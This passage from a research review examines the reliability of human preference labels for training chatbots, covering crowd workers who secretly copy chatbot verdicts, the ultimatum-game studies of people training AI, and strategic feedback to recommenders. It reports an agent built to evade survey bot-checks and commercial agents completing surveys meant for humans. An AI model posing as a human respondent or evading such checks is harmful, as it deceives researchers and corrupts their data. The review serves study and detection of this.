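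Annotators within one dataset also differ in what they reward. In Community Alignment, they disagreed most about whether prose was better than a list. Prose lowered an answer's chance of winning by 48 points overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators preferred it. These differences are at least partly stable, because learning an annotator's taste for lists from up to 16 of her conversations improved predictions of her other choices, though by at most about one point of AUC. Chen and colleagues likewise found stable differences in how much PRISM participants valued length, but knowing more about a participant improved predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points. Most of what can be predicted about a choice comes from tastes that the crowd shares.

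### Whether stated reasons match the features

Some of Community Alignment's annotators also explained their choices in writing. Movva and colleagues had a language model check whether 5,000 of these explanations mentioned any of the four features most active in the pair. 60.4% of the explanations did, compared with 33.3% when the model checked for four random features that were not active in the pair.

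For example, one annotator wrote that she chose an answer about a bicycle tour because its list format made the route easier to follow, and the most active feature was the use of a list instead of prose. If every explanation had a 33.3% chance of matching by luck, about 41% of them must have matched for a reason other than luck to bring the total to 60.4%.

This makes it likely that the program found contrasts that people notice, but it is weaker evidence that those contrasts decided their choices. An annotator who describes the answers will tend to mention something that distinguishes them, even if she chose for another reason. People can also write convincing justifications for answers they never chose, so a match between an annotator's explanation and the answers can't establish why she chose one. The language model also ignored direction, so an annotator who praised a list would count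 as a match for a feature that describes the absence of lists.

Chen and colleagues have better evidence that what people say they want can reflect what they reward, because they compared comments and ratings from different conversations. PRISM participants could write feedback after each conversation. A simple text search found that 7% of them had asked for shorter answers at least once and 24% for longer ones. Participants who asked for shorter answers in some conversations gave length less weight when they rated answers in others. This held even when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations, so the participants can't have been describing ratings they had just given.

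These participants knew their preference about length and could state it. But they seem to have stopped rewarding length more than they started to penalize it. The researchers estimate that someone who asked for shorter answers in every other conversation would give length a weight of about −0.6 points, compared with the average of 5.56.

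## Annotators who let a language model do the work

The studies described so far assume that annotators made their own choices. An annotator could instead paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its verdict. NVIDIA's guidelines forbid this, but the recorded label doesn't show whether the annotator or the chatbot chose the answer. A copied label depends consistently on the two answers, so it isn't noise. But it reflects the annotator's judgement only if she has read both answers and agrees with the verdict.

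### The Mechanical Turk summaries

In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated how often crowd workers used a chatbot to do a writing task. In June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release, they paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. The task came from a 2019 experiment on how information gets lost when people retell it, which would make little sense if workers used a chatbot. The 44 workers submitted 46 different summaries.

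General-purpose detectors worked badly on these texts. GPTZero, for example, recognized only six of ten summaries that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT. So they trained their own classifier on human summaries from the 2019 experiment, the original abstracts, and 320 ChatGPT summaries of the same abstracts. It correctly classified about 99% of summaries left out of training, and 97% when their abstracts were left out too.

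The classifier estimates the probability that each summary came from ChatGPT. Of the 46 summaries, 21 (46%) scored above 50% and 15 (33%) scored above 98%. The published range of 33 to 46% comes from these two cutoffs and doesn't account for sampling error. With so few summaries, the 95% interval is 31% to 61% for the 50% cutoff and 20% to 45% for the 98% cutoff.

The researchers say they combined the classifier with keystroke records to make their estimate, but they used the records only to check the classifier afterwards. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier rated all five as human. They had pasted text into the other 41, though often this was just wording from the abstract. Thirteen of the 41 shared little wording with the abstract, and 10 of those 13 scored above the strict cutoff, as one would expect if workers had pasted them from a chatbot.

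Five typed summaries are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 30% of human summaries would still get all five right 17% of the time. A worker who wrote her summary in a word processor and pasted it in would also look much like someone who had used ChatGPT.

### Asking workers not to use a model

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task a month later with 168 workers on Prolific (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). They estimated that 33% to 35% of these summaries came from a language model, depending on which of three counting methods they used. This time the keystroke records supported the classifier more strongly. The classifier, which had no information about copying, flagged 55% of the summaries whose writers had copied text and only 9% of the others.

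They then randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the task. Some workers saw no request about language models, some read a request to summarize "in your own words", and some read that they must not use ChatGPT and that the researchers would monitor them. The page either worked normally, showed the abstract as an image, or blocked copying and pasting. The table gives the estimated share of summaries that came from a language model.

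| Request | Normal page | Abstract as an image | Copying and pasting blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Use your own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Do not use ChatGPT | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

The direct request and the obstacles each reduced language model use a little, and together they reduced it by almost half. The polite request for the worker's own words had no clear effect. Some of the remaining 16% may be false alarms, since in the earlier study the classifier also flagged 9% of summaries from people who copied nothing.

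Asking workers afterwards gave lower figures. In the version with no restrictions, 15.8% admitted using an AI tool, after the researchers promised that an admission would not affect their pay or account. Of the 31 workers who left near-certain signs of using ChatGPT, such as finishing faster than anyone could plausibly read and type, only 11 admitted it.

Preventing model use may also have made the summaries worse. Summaries that the classifier flagged as model-written kept 40% of the key terms from the abstract, compared with 31% for the others. Among the summaries it rated as human, the direct request lowered this share by 6.2 percentage points. Workers may have put in less effort after the request, or it may have stopped some from using a model in ways the classifier would have missed.

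### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Later estimates vary widely between platforms. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about privacy and drones in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who both copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted an answer to every open question, or who admitted using a language model. They flagged 8% of the 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk, even though both groups needed an approval rate above 98% to take part.

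Some of the Mechanical Turk participants may not have been separate people. About 41% of them had closely related internet addresses, compared with none of the Prolific participants. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that people buy and sell Mechanical Turk worker identities on Facebook. It quotes a researcher named Litman, who found that apparent bots are often people in other countries who speak little English and want the money.

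Xu and Malkin also tested two ways of preventing model use. They asked another 50 Prolific participants to agree not to use AI and flagged none of them, but the drop from four flagged participants to none could easily be chance. On Mechanical Turk they blocked pasting, but this didn't get everyone to do the task properly. At least 27.5% of participants may still have used a language model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

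Researchers often look for unusually fast completion as a sign of model use, but it may be a poor one. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowds. Forty-four had noticed language model use, and 28 of them named fast completion as a sign. But the participants whom Xu and Malkin suspected of using a model took a median of ten minutes, compared with six for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no support for checking only the fastest workers.

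All these studies infer model use from text, behaviour or workers' own admissions. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) instead used the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, along with records of all their Prolific submissions, to observe it directly. A language model read the chats that took place during each submission and judged whether ChatGPT had supplied or materially contributed to an answer.

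Workers had used ChatGPT in 7,100 of 712,930 submissions, or 1.0%. The rate did not noticeably rise between December 2022 and February 2026. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

The true rate could be higher, because three-quarters of these workers also used another AI service more than once a month and the researchers couldn't see those chats. It could also be lower, because the study included only weekly ChatGPT users, who probably get help from it more often than other workers. Even a rate three times as high would be far below the estimate of about a third for summaries. The two results are compatible, because most online studies don't ask people to summarize a medical abstract.

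Because a few annotators account for most of the language model use, the average rate is a poor guide to any one labelling job. If a few prolific annotators produce most of a dataset, the share of labels copied from a model depends mainly on whether any of them is a heavy user.

People also seem to underreport their AI use in surveys. Sehgal and colleagues asked 504 other Prolific workers directly whether they had ever used AI to help with a study, and 11.3% said yes. Another 1,996 were asked only how many statements on a list were true, so they could count the one about AI use without revealing their answer to it. That method gave an estimate of 14.2%. About 63% of the people surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. If they behaved like the 408 people whose histories the researchers saw, around 43% of everyone surveyed should have said yes. Some may have forgotten a single use among hundreds of studies,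 or not counted a quick question as help.

Workers who use a chatbot run little risk of losing their pay. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, about the same share as for the rest. In 60 of the assisted submissions with a payment decision, the chats showed that the study had banned AI, and researchers approved all 60. Prolific offers researchers a tool for detecting language-model use. It checks only open-ended answers, but 52.6% of the assisted submissions involved help with a choice, a rating or another fixed-format answer.

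### Programs that complete the whole task

With an agent, a program that operates a web page by itself, the worker doesn't even have to copy text. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that gave coherent, humanlike survey answers and evaded the checks meant to catch it. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing the checks in one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a platform that tracks identity, devices and behaviour over time. They also note that Westwood withheld the code, so others can't verify the result. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the answer.

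Agents seem to have been rare on these platforms so far. Sehgal and colleagues cite an estimate that agents make up at most 1% of respondents on most of the platforms. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test that used a video to tell people from agents. In that test, 98% of the people from Prolific passed, compared with 17% of the agents.

Xu and Malkin tried three commercial agents on their drone survey in February 2026. Google's Gemini refused in all 90 attempts. Anthropic's Claude completed the ordinary version in 17 of 30 attempts, but never completed the version that asked for human answers. Perplexity's agent completed the ordinary version in 21 of 30 attempts and the other version 7 times. When the survey asked about AI use, both agents nearly always disclosed it. A labelling site could easily ask for human answers and ask about AI use, but this would not stop a worker who had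 built an agent to ignore the request and not disclose AI use.

Detecting agents from their answers alone is hard. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that detectors could recognize fully generated answers and some revised ones, but did little better than chance on surveys that agents had completed in the role of a particular person. Looking for patterns across all of a respondent's answers raised the average AUC for agents from 0.61 to 0.75. That might be accurate enough to choose which respondents to investigate, but not to justify refusing to pay them.

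### Summaries, reasons and clicks

No published study appears to have measured how many pairwise preference labels come from a chatbot. Estimates for summaries don't apply to these labels, because an annotator who only has to click saves much less effort by using a chatbot.

How much time an annotator saves by using a chatbot depends on the length of the answers. At 240 words a minute, she needs just over a minute to read two answers of the length used in PreferRead, and nearly two and a half minutes to read two typical answers from HelpSteer3-Preference. If pasting everything into a chatbot and reading its verdict takes half a minute, she saves about 40 seconds on the shorter answers, or nothing if she would only have skimmed them. She saves about two minutes on the longer ones, and more if the job also includes checking facts and writing reasons.

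Some workers get help from a language model when choosing between options. About half of the assisted submissions on Prolific involved fixed-format answers, and 55% involved subjective answers such as attitudes, preferences or evaluations. We can't calculate from these figures how often workers get help with preference labels without knowing how many such questions they answered unaided. Assistance was more common in longer and better-paid submissions. This fits the idea that people outsource the work that takes the most effort, although using a chatbot may also lengthen a submission.

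An annotator can also choose an answer herself and ask a chatbot to write the reason. Something like this may have happened in Xu and Malkin's survey. Of the 46 participants they suspected of using a chatbot, 15 got a simple multiple-choice question about a paragraph wrong, although ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly. Those 15 probably answered it without help and without reading carefully. Of the other participants, 91% answered correctly, but 41 of the 46 suspected participants were on Mechanical Turk, so part of this difference may be due to the platform.

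If annotators divide preference labelling in the same way, using written reasons to check quality will lead developers to trust labels that annotators chose at random, because a chatbot can write a fluent and specific defence of either answer. Detecting that a chatbot wrote the reason doesn't show whether the annotator judged the answers herself, since an annotator with poor English might choose carefully and get help only with the wording.

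### Why an agreement check rewards copying

Suppose that people agree with each other on 63% of pairs, as Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers did, and with a particular chatbot on 65%. Suppose also that the chatbot always gives the same verdict on the same pair. If 40% of the labels secretly come from it, then two labels for the same pair are both copies in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of cases. Exactly one is a copy in 48% of cases, and neither is in 36%. Overall,

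agreement = 0.16 × 1 + 0.48 × 0.65 + 0.36 × 0.63 = 0.70

If each side wins half the time, kappa rises from 0.26 to 0.40. The labels would look more reliable to the developer, although people had made only 60% of them. The table repeats the calculation for other shares, assuming that each annotator copies either everything or nothing.

| Share of labels copied | Overall agreement | Honest annotator's agreement with others | Copier's agreement with others |
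|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 63% | 65% |
| 20% | 65% | 63% | 72% |
| 40% | 70% | 64% | 79% |
| 60% | 77% | 64% | 86% |

Copying makes no visible difference to overall agreement at the 1% rate that Sehgal and colleagues observed. When copying is common, filtering annotators by agreement makes the problem much worse. If 40% of annotators copy and the developer keeps only the half who agree most with the others, all the copiers will remain. The chatbot will then have produced 80% of the remaining labels, and agreement will be 87%. A rise in agreement after filtering, like the one NVIDIA reported for HelpSteer2, is therefore no evidence against copying.

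With 40% of labels copied, overall agreement will rise as long as the chatbot matches people on more than 51% of pairs, so the result hardly depends on the 65% figure. It depends more on whether copiers get the same verdict as one another. If they use different chatbots that agree with each other on only 85% of pairs, overall agreement will be 67% instead of 70%. Most pairs of real models that Dsouza and Kovatchev compared agreed closely, with a kappa above 0.8.

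Checking annotators against questions with known answers can also reward those who copy from a chatbot. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) had 73 people and more than 40 language model set-ups decide whether "they" in a Reddit comment referred to a group, to people in general or to one particular person. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time, while Prolific workers were right about 69% of the time. Only one person did better than the model. On a task like this, a developer who kept the most accurate annotators would favour those who secretly used a chatbot. That might be welcome for factual questions, but an annotator who copies can pass every factual test and still give the developer no information about what people prefer.

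### Detecting copied clicks

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, tried to detect copied labels using only the annotators' choices. They took MultiPref's 10,461 comparisons and replaced some of the annotators with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied GPT-4's labels, some chose at random, and some nearly always gave the dataset's most common label.

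Ranking annotators by how often they agreed with others did not separate the cheaters well. The average AUC was 0.65. In the worst tenth of the simulations it was 0.40 or less, so cheaters tended to rank above honest annotators in those runs. The researchers also found that GPT-4's labels were more closely related to a human annotator's than two experts' labels were to each other, so the assumption that a chatbot agrees with people slightly more than they agree among themselves is realistic.

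Their own method gives annotators credit only for agreement that the chatbot can't explain. The developer first asks the chatbot to label the pairs itself. Among the pairs on which it prefers the first answer, two annotators who copy it will always choose the first answer, so their labels match as often on two different pairs as on the same pair. The score is the rate of matching on the same pair minus the rate on different pairs, so copiers get zero. Two careful annotators might both notice a flaw that the chatbot missed and choose the second answer on that pair. Their labels then match more often on the same pair than on different pairs, which gives them a positive score.

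This raised the average AUC to 0.85 and the 10th percentile to 0.77. The test was favourable in that the simulated copiers copied every label and the developer knew they used GPT-4. When the developer doesn't know which model annotators use, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating a score for each likely model and taking the lowest.

The method can also penalize honest annotators. Someone whose taste matches the chatbot's will get a low score, however carefully she reads, because the chatbot's verdicts already explain her agreement with others. If a developer removes everyone with a low score, the remaining labels will come disproportionately from people who disagree with the chatbot. The method needs several people to judge the same pair, so it can't find copied labels in a dataset with only one label per pair.

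## People who change their answers to teach an AI

Even annotators who make every choice themselves may choose differently when they know an AI will learn from them. To test this, researchers have to tell some people that an AI will learn from their choices, say nothing about it to others, and compare the two groups. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool of Washington University in St. Louis have run a series of such experiments since 2023, using a bargaining game rather than comparisons of chatbot answers.

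### Turning down money

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. The players get the proposed amounts if the responder accepts, and nothing if she rejects. A responder who rejects $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to deny the proposer $8. People often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total, although someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. One prominent explanation is that low offers make people angry enough to pay to punish the proposer.

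The game is useful here because responders must give up money to teach an AI to be fair. For *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 people from Prolific each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from other people. The researchers counted offers of $1 to $3 as unfair. They told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI, which they would meet in a follow-up session. In every round, these participants saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". The other 103 heard nothing about training.

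The group training an AI accepted fewer unfair offers than the control group (p = 0.01) and about as many fair ones (p = 0.58). The effect differed significantly between unfair and fair offers (F = 8.97, p = 0.003).

Participants gave up very little money, though. The researchers paid each participant 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so a $3 offer was worth 15 cents, and only if that round was chosen. If each amount appeared equally often, rejecting every unfair offer cost about five cents on average, while the basic pay for the six-minute task was 85 cents. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might put their own earnings first if more money were at stake.

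The participants also had a selfish reason to reject low offers. The follow-up session paid 15% instead of 5%, so an AI that had learned to offer $5 instead of $2 could add 45 cents to a participant's bonus. Kool told TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, that giving up a little now to gain more later was "not super surprising".

### Removing the selfish reason

The second experiment, with 335 people, added a group who knew they were training an AI that only other participants would face. The table shows how much less often each training group accepted offers than its control group, in standard deviations calculated from the published test results.

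| Group | Unfair offers | Fair offers |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, would meet the AI | 0.36 | No clear difference |
| Second experiment, would meet the AI | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Second experiment, others would meet the AI | 0.69 | 0.29 |

People who trained the AI for others rejected unfair offers about as often as those who trained it for themselves. With groups of this size, the result rules out a difference much larger than 0.3 standard deviations, so self-interest can explain at most about half of the shift from the control group. The shift is moderate. If acceptance rates follow a bell curve, a random person training the AI for others would accept fewer unfair offers than a random person in the control group about 69% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

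Unlike in the first experiment, both training groups also accepted fewer fair offers. The difference was in the $4 offers, which the researchers had classed as fair although they leave the proposer with $6. The groups treated higher offers alike. This fits an attempt to teach equal sharing and counts against carelessness, which would have led people to reject more $5 and $6 offers too.

Treiman and colleagues point out that participants might have trained the AI fairly for others in the hope that others would do the same for them. TRIADS describes a further version in which nobody in the study would meet the AI, and the results were very similar. An exchange of favours is therefore an unlikely explanation, but it is also unclear why participants would teach the AI when no other participant could benefit. They may have assumed that someone would use it elsewhere, or they may not have been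 thinking about its future users.

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) put selfishness and fairness in conflict. This time the AI was learning to respond to proposals, and in a follow-up session either the participants or other people would make proposals to it. A participant who wanted money and expected to bargain with the AI had two reasons to accept low offers. She would be paid for accepting them, and the AI might learn to accept them too, so that she could keep $8 of $10 in the follow-up instead of $5.

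Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. If they had been steering the AI for financial gain, they would have accepted these offers, so this is the strongest evidence in the series against that explanation. It is weaker evidence that they were trying to teach the AI, because people also reject unfair offers when no AI is involved. The researchers conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition, shaped by social norms, than on working out what would benefit them.

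### Teaching or a reminder to be fair

The experiments show that people chose differently when they knew an AI was learning, but they don't show that people did so to influence what it learned. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the researchers did not ask participants about their motives. Kool suggested in the same article that people may not have been thinking about future consequences, and that the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. On this explanation, the message about training reminds people of a norm they already hold, and they follow it more strictly.

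Participants also didn't know how the AI would learn from their choices. Rejections would teach an AI that maximizes its own earnings to offer more, but they would teach an AI that minimizes the responder's earnings to keep making the same offers, because a rejection leaves the responder with nothing. Participants who rejected low offers to teach fairness must have assumed that the AI would learn to make fairer ones. Treiman and colleagues expect that people would adapt their choices if they knew the AI's goal.

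The training groups may also have behaved more fairly because they felt watched, since only they saw a webcam icon. Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that the researchers removed the icon in a later experiment and people still gave up money. This makes the icon an unlikely cause, but participants still knew that something would study their choices. A better control group would believe that a person would study their choices and that no AI would learn from them.

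*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies of roughly 200 to 300 people each. The researchers invited participants to play again and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. People who had trained one in the first session came back after two or three days, according to Government Technology, and kept behaving as they had before.

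Someone who rejects offers only to teach an AI has no reason to continue once it has stopped learning. The researchers conclude that the behaviour had become a habit, although a few minutes of play is little time to form one. Participants may also have wanted to be consistent, or the first session may have changed what they considered an acceptable offer, in which case their later choices were sincere.

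Together, these experiments favour a social norm over financial gain as the explanation for the shift. They don't show whether people meant to pass the norm on to the AI or just followed it more closely themselves. The resulting data may look the same to a developer. But if people are deliberately teaching the AI, the shift should depend on what they are told about what it learns and who will use it, whereas if they are only being reminded of the norm, the shift should occur whatever the AI does with the data.

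### Whether people read about the training

*Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) varied what people could find out about the training. In its first experiment, some participants could decide whether to let their choices train an AI, and some could read how the AI would learn from their data for future participants. Most agreed to the training, but most didn't read the information. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about any training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers.

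The researchers conclude that telling people about AI training changes their behaviour only if they engage with the information. But participants chose whether to read it, and people who care about fairness may be more likely to do so. Suppose 20% of people would choose to read the information and would reject 70% of unfair offers with or without it, while everyone else would reject 50%. Readers would then appear to have changed their behaviour even though the information had no effect. People who skipped it would reject 50% of unfair offers, compared with 54% in a group that never had the option, a difference small enough to miss.

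The researchers controlled who had the option to read, so comparing everyone who had it with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem. In the example, both groups would reject 54%. If reading does change behaviour, the group with the option should reject more, though the difference would be small when few people read.

A second experiment compared brief and detailed information. People spent about as long on each and changed their behaviour by a similar amount, so adding detail seems to make little difference.

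In the 2023 experiments, by contrast, the message about training changed behaviour without any optional reading. One likely reason is that the instructions mentioned the training and every round included a reminder, so participants were unlikely to forget it. Annotators might respond in the same way. Someone who accepted a clause about AI training when she signed up might rarely think about it while labelling, whereas Bai and colleagues put their warning not to "reward the AI" for falsehoods in the task instructions.

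### From offers to chatbot answers

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites the ultimatum game studies as evidence that annotators sometimes override their own judgements to teach a model the norms they want it to have. This claim goes beyond the experiments, in which participants decided whether to accept money and were not asked to compare texts.

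In the game, the responder's interest in money conflicts with her sense of fairness, and knowing that an AI is learning may decide which one she acts on. A paid annotator usually earns the same whichever answer she picks, so she has no such conflict. This could make teaching rarer in preference labels, because the better answer and the better lesson usually coincide. It could also make teaching easier when they differ, because she loses no money by choosing the better lesson.

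The control groups are also hard to compare. A responder who knows nothing about AI training is only deciding whether to take the money, but an annotator asked which answer is better is already judging how a chatbot ought to respond, even if she believes that nobody will train on her label. Telling her about the training may therefore have little effect on her choice.

People may be more likely to change their behaviour when a system learns from what they do than when it asks for their opinion. Treiman told Government Technology that she swipes quickly past some videos so the recommendation algorithm will show her fewer like them. She also suggested that people training a self-driving car might drive more carefully than usual. A car that learned from them could be dangerous in a city where other drivers expect it to run a yellow light.

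A similar gap could appear in a chatbot's training data. Suppose people would choose a joking answer over a plain one 60% of the time for their own enjoyment, but only 45% of the time when they think about what the chatbot should learn. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the joking answer would score 0.4 points above the plain one in the first case and 0.2 points below it in the second. A developer would need the first score to predict what users will enjoy and the second to learn how people think a chatbot should behave.

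### What training and wording do to labels

How researchers train annotators or word the question can also change the labels, even if nobody is trying to teach an AI. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this by having participants compare pairs of short paths on a map instead of text. Participants first learned the rules of a delivery game, in which a vehicle lost one point for each move, gained one for a coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal.

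People can compare two paths by the points scored along each (partial return) or by how far each falls short of the best possible decisions (regret). Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal. One path takes three moves away from the goal and picks up three coins, for a total of 0 points. The other takes three moves towards the goal and scores −3. Someone judging by partial return should prefer the path with the coins. Someone judging by regret should prefer the direct path, because it leads to a final score of 45, while the other leaves the vehicle eight moves from the goal and able to finish with only 42.

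With a gap of three points in each case, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 95% of people judging by points will choose the coins and 95% of those judging by decisions will choose the direct path. The two groups can agree completely about what everything on the map is worth and still give opposite labels.

The researchers tried several ways of moving people towards one standard or the other.

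| Change | People per group | Towards judging by points | Towards judging by decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page shows the relevant figure for each path | 39 to 43 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Training in how to calculate the figure | 10 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| The same training, followed by labels for a different game | 10 | Clear shift | No clear shift |
| A differently worded question | 9 | Small shift | No clear shift |

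Participants used the figures on the page without being told to. Only training in the simpler standard carried over to a new game. People who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating and following the method, so the researchers suspect that these participants were tired.

To test the effect of wording, the researchers asked one group which path they preferred, another which had "better immediate outcomes" and a third which reflected "better decision-making". Asking about outcomes led people to judge slightly more by points (p < 0.05). Asking about decision-making made no clear difference, perhaps because people already tended to judge that way. Before any training, participants' choices fitted the regret standard fairly well. People asked only which path they prefer may therefore already be judging how the vehicle ought to behave, much as an annotator may judge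 how a chatbot ought to answer.

Wording can also have unintended effects. In another version of the game, tunnels sent the vehicle to a random place on the map. The researchers asked which path people would prefer "to start with", hoping to make them consider where the vehicle ended up. The question did not clearly have this effect, but it made people's labels more consistent with judging paths by the decisions made.

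These wording effects are uncertain. The statistical tests compared individual labels, but the labels came from only nine or ten people in each group, so one or two unusual participants could have produced a small shift. The results for training are more convincing because the shifts were larger, as are the results for displayed figures, which come from about four times as many people.

The conflict between points and decisions also matters less for chatbots. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most RLHF for language models treats an answer as a single step, so the two standards make the same predictions. Their predictions could differ when annotators compare long conversations or the work of an agent. An agent might make a poor decision and get a good result by luck, and annotators would then need to know whether to judge the decision or the result.

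With text, too, if instructions tell annotators what counts as better, a shift in their labels may show only that they followed the instructions. Anthropic's annotators who avoided rewarding false statements would have produced the same labels whether they wanted to teach the chatbot honesty or were following the guidelines.

### Testing for teaching in preference labels

None of these experiments varied what people comparing chatbot answers were told about how their labels would be used. A direct test could give two randomly assigned groups the same pairs and the same question, but tell one group that a chatbot would train on their labels and the other that the labels were only for a study of readers' tastes. Both groups would need equally strong reasons to be careful. Otherwise, their labels might differ just because the message about training made people read more closely.

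The pairs would also need to include answers that people enjoy but might not want a chatbot to imitate, such as a funny but rude reply. If the message lowered the share choosing such answers from 50% to 45%, the researchers would need about 1,600 independent labels per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. They would need more in practice, because labels from the same person are not independent.

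Even a large test could fail to detect teaching if annotators wanted to teach different things. In the ultimatum game, most people have a similar idea of a fair split, so their choices move in the same direction. With chatbot answers, one annotator might favor short answers to teach the model brevity while another favors detailed ones to teach it thoroughness. These changes could cancel out in the average and appear only as extra disagreement.

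Researchers could look for such shifts by having the same people label twice, once for a study of readers' tastes and once to train an AI. The study of readers' tastes would have to come first, because the persistence in the ultimatum game suggests that people who start by training an AI may keep labeling the same way afterwards. A control group would have to do the readers' tastes task twice to show how much people's choices change anyway.

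## Voters and users who try to steer the outcome

People who steer give false feedback to serve their own interest, unlike those who teach an AI without personal gain. The best experiment on similar behaviour studied music listeners shaping their own recommendations, not paid labellers.

### Listeners who shape their own recommendations

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player with buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart songs. They recruited 750 people through CloudResearch Connect and analysed the behaviour of 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions. The player picked songs at random regardless of what participants did, so the researchers could vary what people believed about the algorithm without changing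 the music they heard.

The researchers told half of the participants that an algorithm would learn their taste and recommend songs to them at the end, and the other half that the study was about what music people in general like. Before the second session, one group read that the algorithm would rely more on likes and dislikes, and another that it would rely more on how long they listened to each song. A third group got no such information and was asked to behave as they would on a service like Spotify.

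| What participants believed | Compared with | Likes and dislikes per session | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| They would get recommendations | A study of general taste | +3.6 | 3.0 more skips within five seconds, 6.9 more clicks on other controls, less time per song |
| The algorithm attends more to likes and dislikes | No information | +2.9 | No clear change |
| The algorithm attends more to listening time | No information | −3.0 | No clear change |

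People who thought the algorithm tracked their likes and dislikes rated an average of 11.7 songs, about 80% more than the 6.4 rated by people who thought it tracked listening time. Those who expected recommendations spent about a fifth less time on each song, as if they were sorting through the music instead of enjoying it.

Cen and colleagues argue that participants were not just doing what they thought the researchers wanted. This is convincing for the effect of promising recommendations, because each participant saw only one description of the study and the promise also changed clicks that nobody had mentioned. It is less convincing for the effect of describing the algorithm, because telling people that an algorithm tracks their likes comes close to asking them to use the like button. If participants used this information to get better recommendations, it should have had a larger effect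 on those who expected recommendations, but the researchers found no clear sign of that.

Extra likes may still be truthful. Someone who normally likes only her favourite songs might like every song she enjoys once she expects recommendations. The researchers count any change made with future recommendations in mind as strategic, even if the extra feedback is truthful. In the narrower sense, she is steering only if her clicks misrepresent her taste, and we can't tell that from the number of clicks.

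Participants gave clearer examples in their comments afterwards. One hated the Blink-182 song that came up in the study but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk music. Another sometimes withheld a thumbs-up from a song they liked, to avoid a feed full of similar artists. Asked an open question about whether they ever "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it, 47% described doing so on platforms they use, 28% did not, and 25% gave unclear answers.

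The 47% figure is rough. The researchers had ChatGPT sort the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share it counted as strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across sessions. The question also gave examples of strategic behaviour, which may have led people to recall something they had done only once or twice.

The experiment also offers some evidence that people do this more when they have more to gain. Among people who used music services more than once a week, the promise of recommendations added 4.7 likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 among the rest (p = 0.03). Frequent users may also just be more comfortable with the buttons. The researchers had expected younger people to respond more, but both age groups changed their behaviour. Those under 35 mostly skipped more songs, while older participants rated more.

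### Three kinds of bad vote

Unlike a listener's clicks, which shape her own feed, votes on Chatbot Arena shape a public ranking. A high rank can bring a company customers, publicity and funding. Outsiders can also have a stake, because some bet on the ranking. Struct's *will google have the top ai model on august 31* shows a 2025 betting market, with 3,554 traders and a volume of $2 million, that paid out according to which company led the Arena ranking. A market on the best model in November drew about $1.95 million across two sites, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model*.

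Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, distinguish three kinds of vote that could make such a ranking unreliable. Apathetic votes are random clicks by people who don't care. Adversarial votes are attempts to steer the ranking by promoting a particular model whatever it writes. Arbitrary votes are sincere, but they are cast on questions where people share no standard for what makes one answer better.

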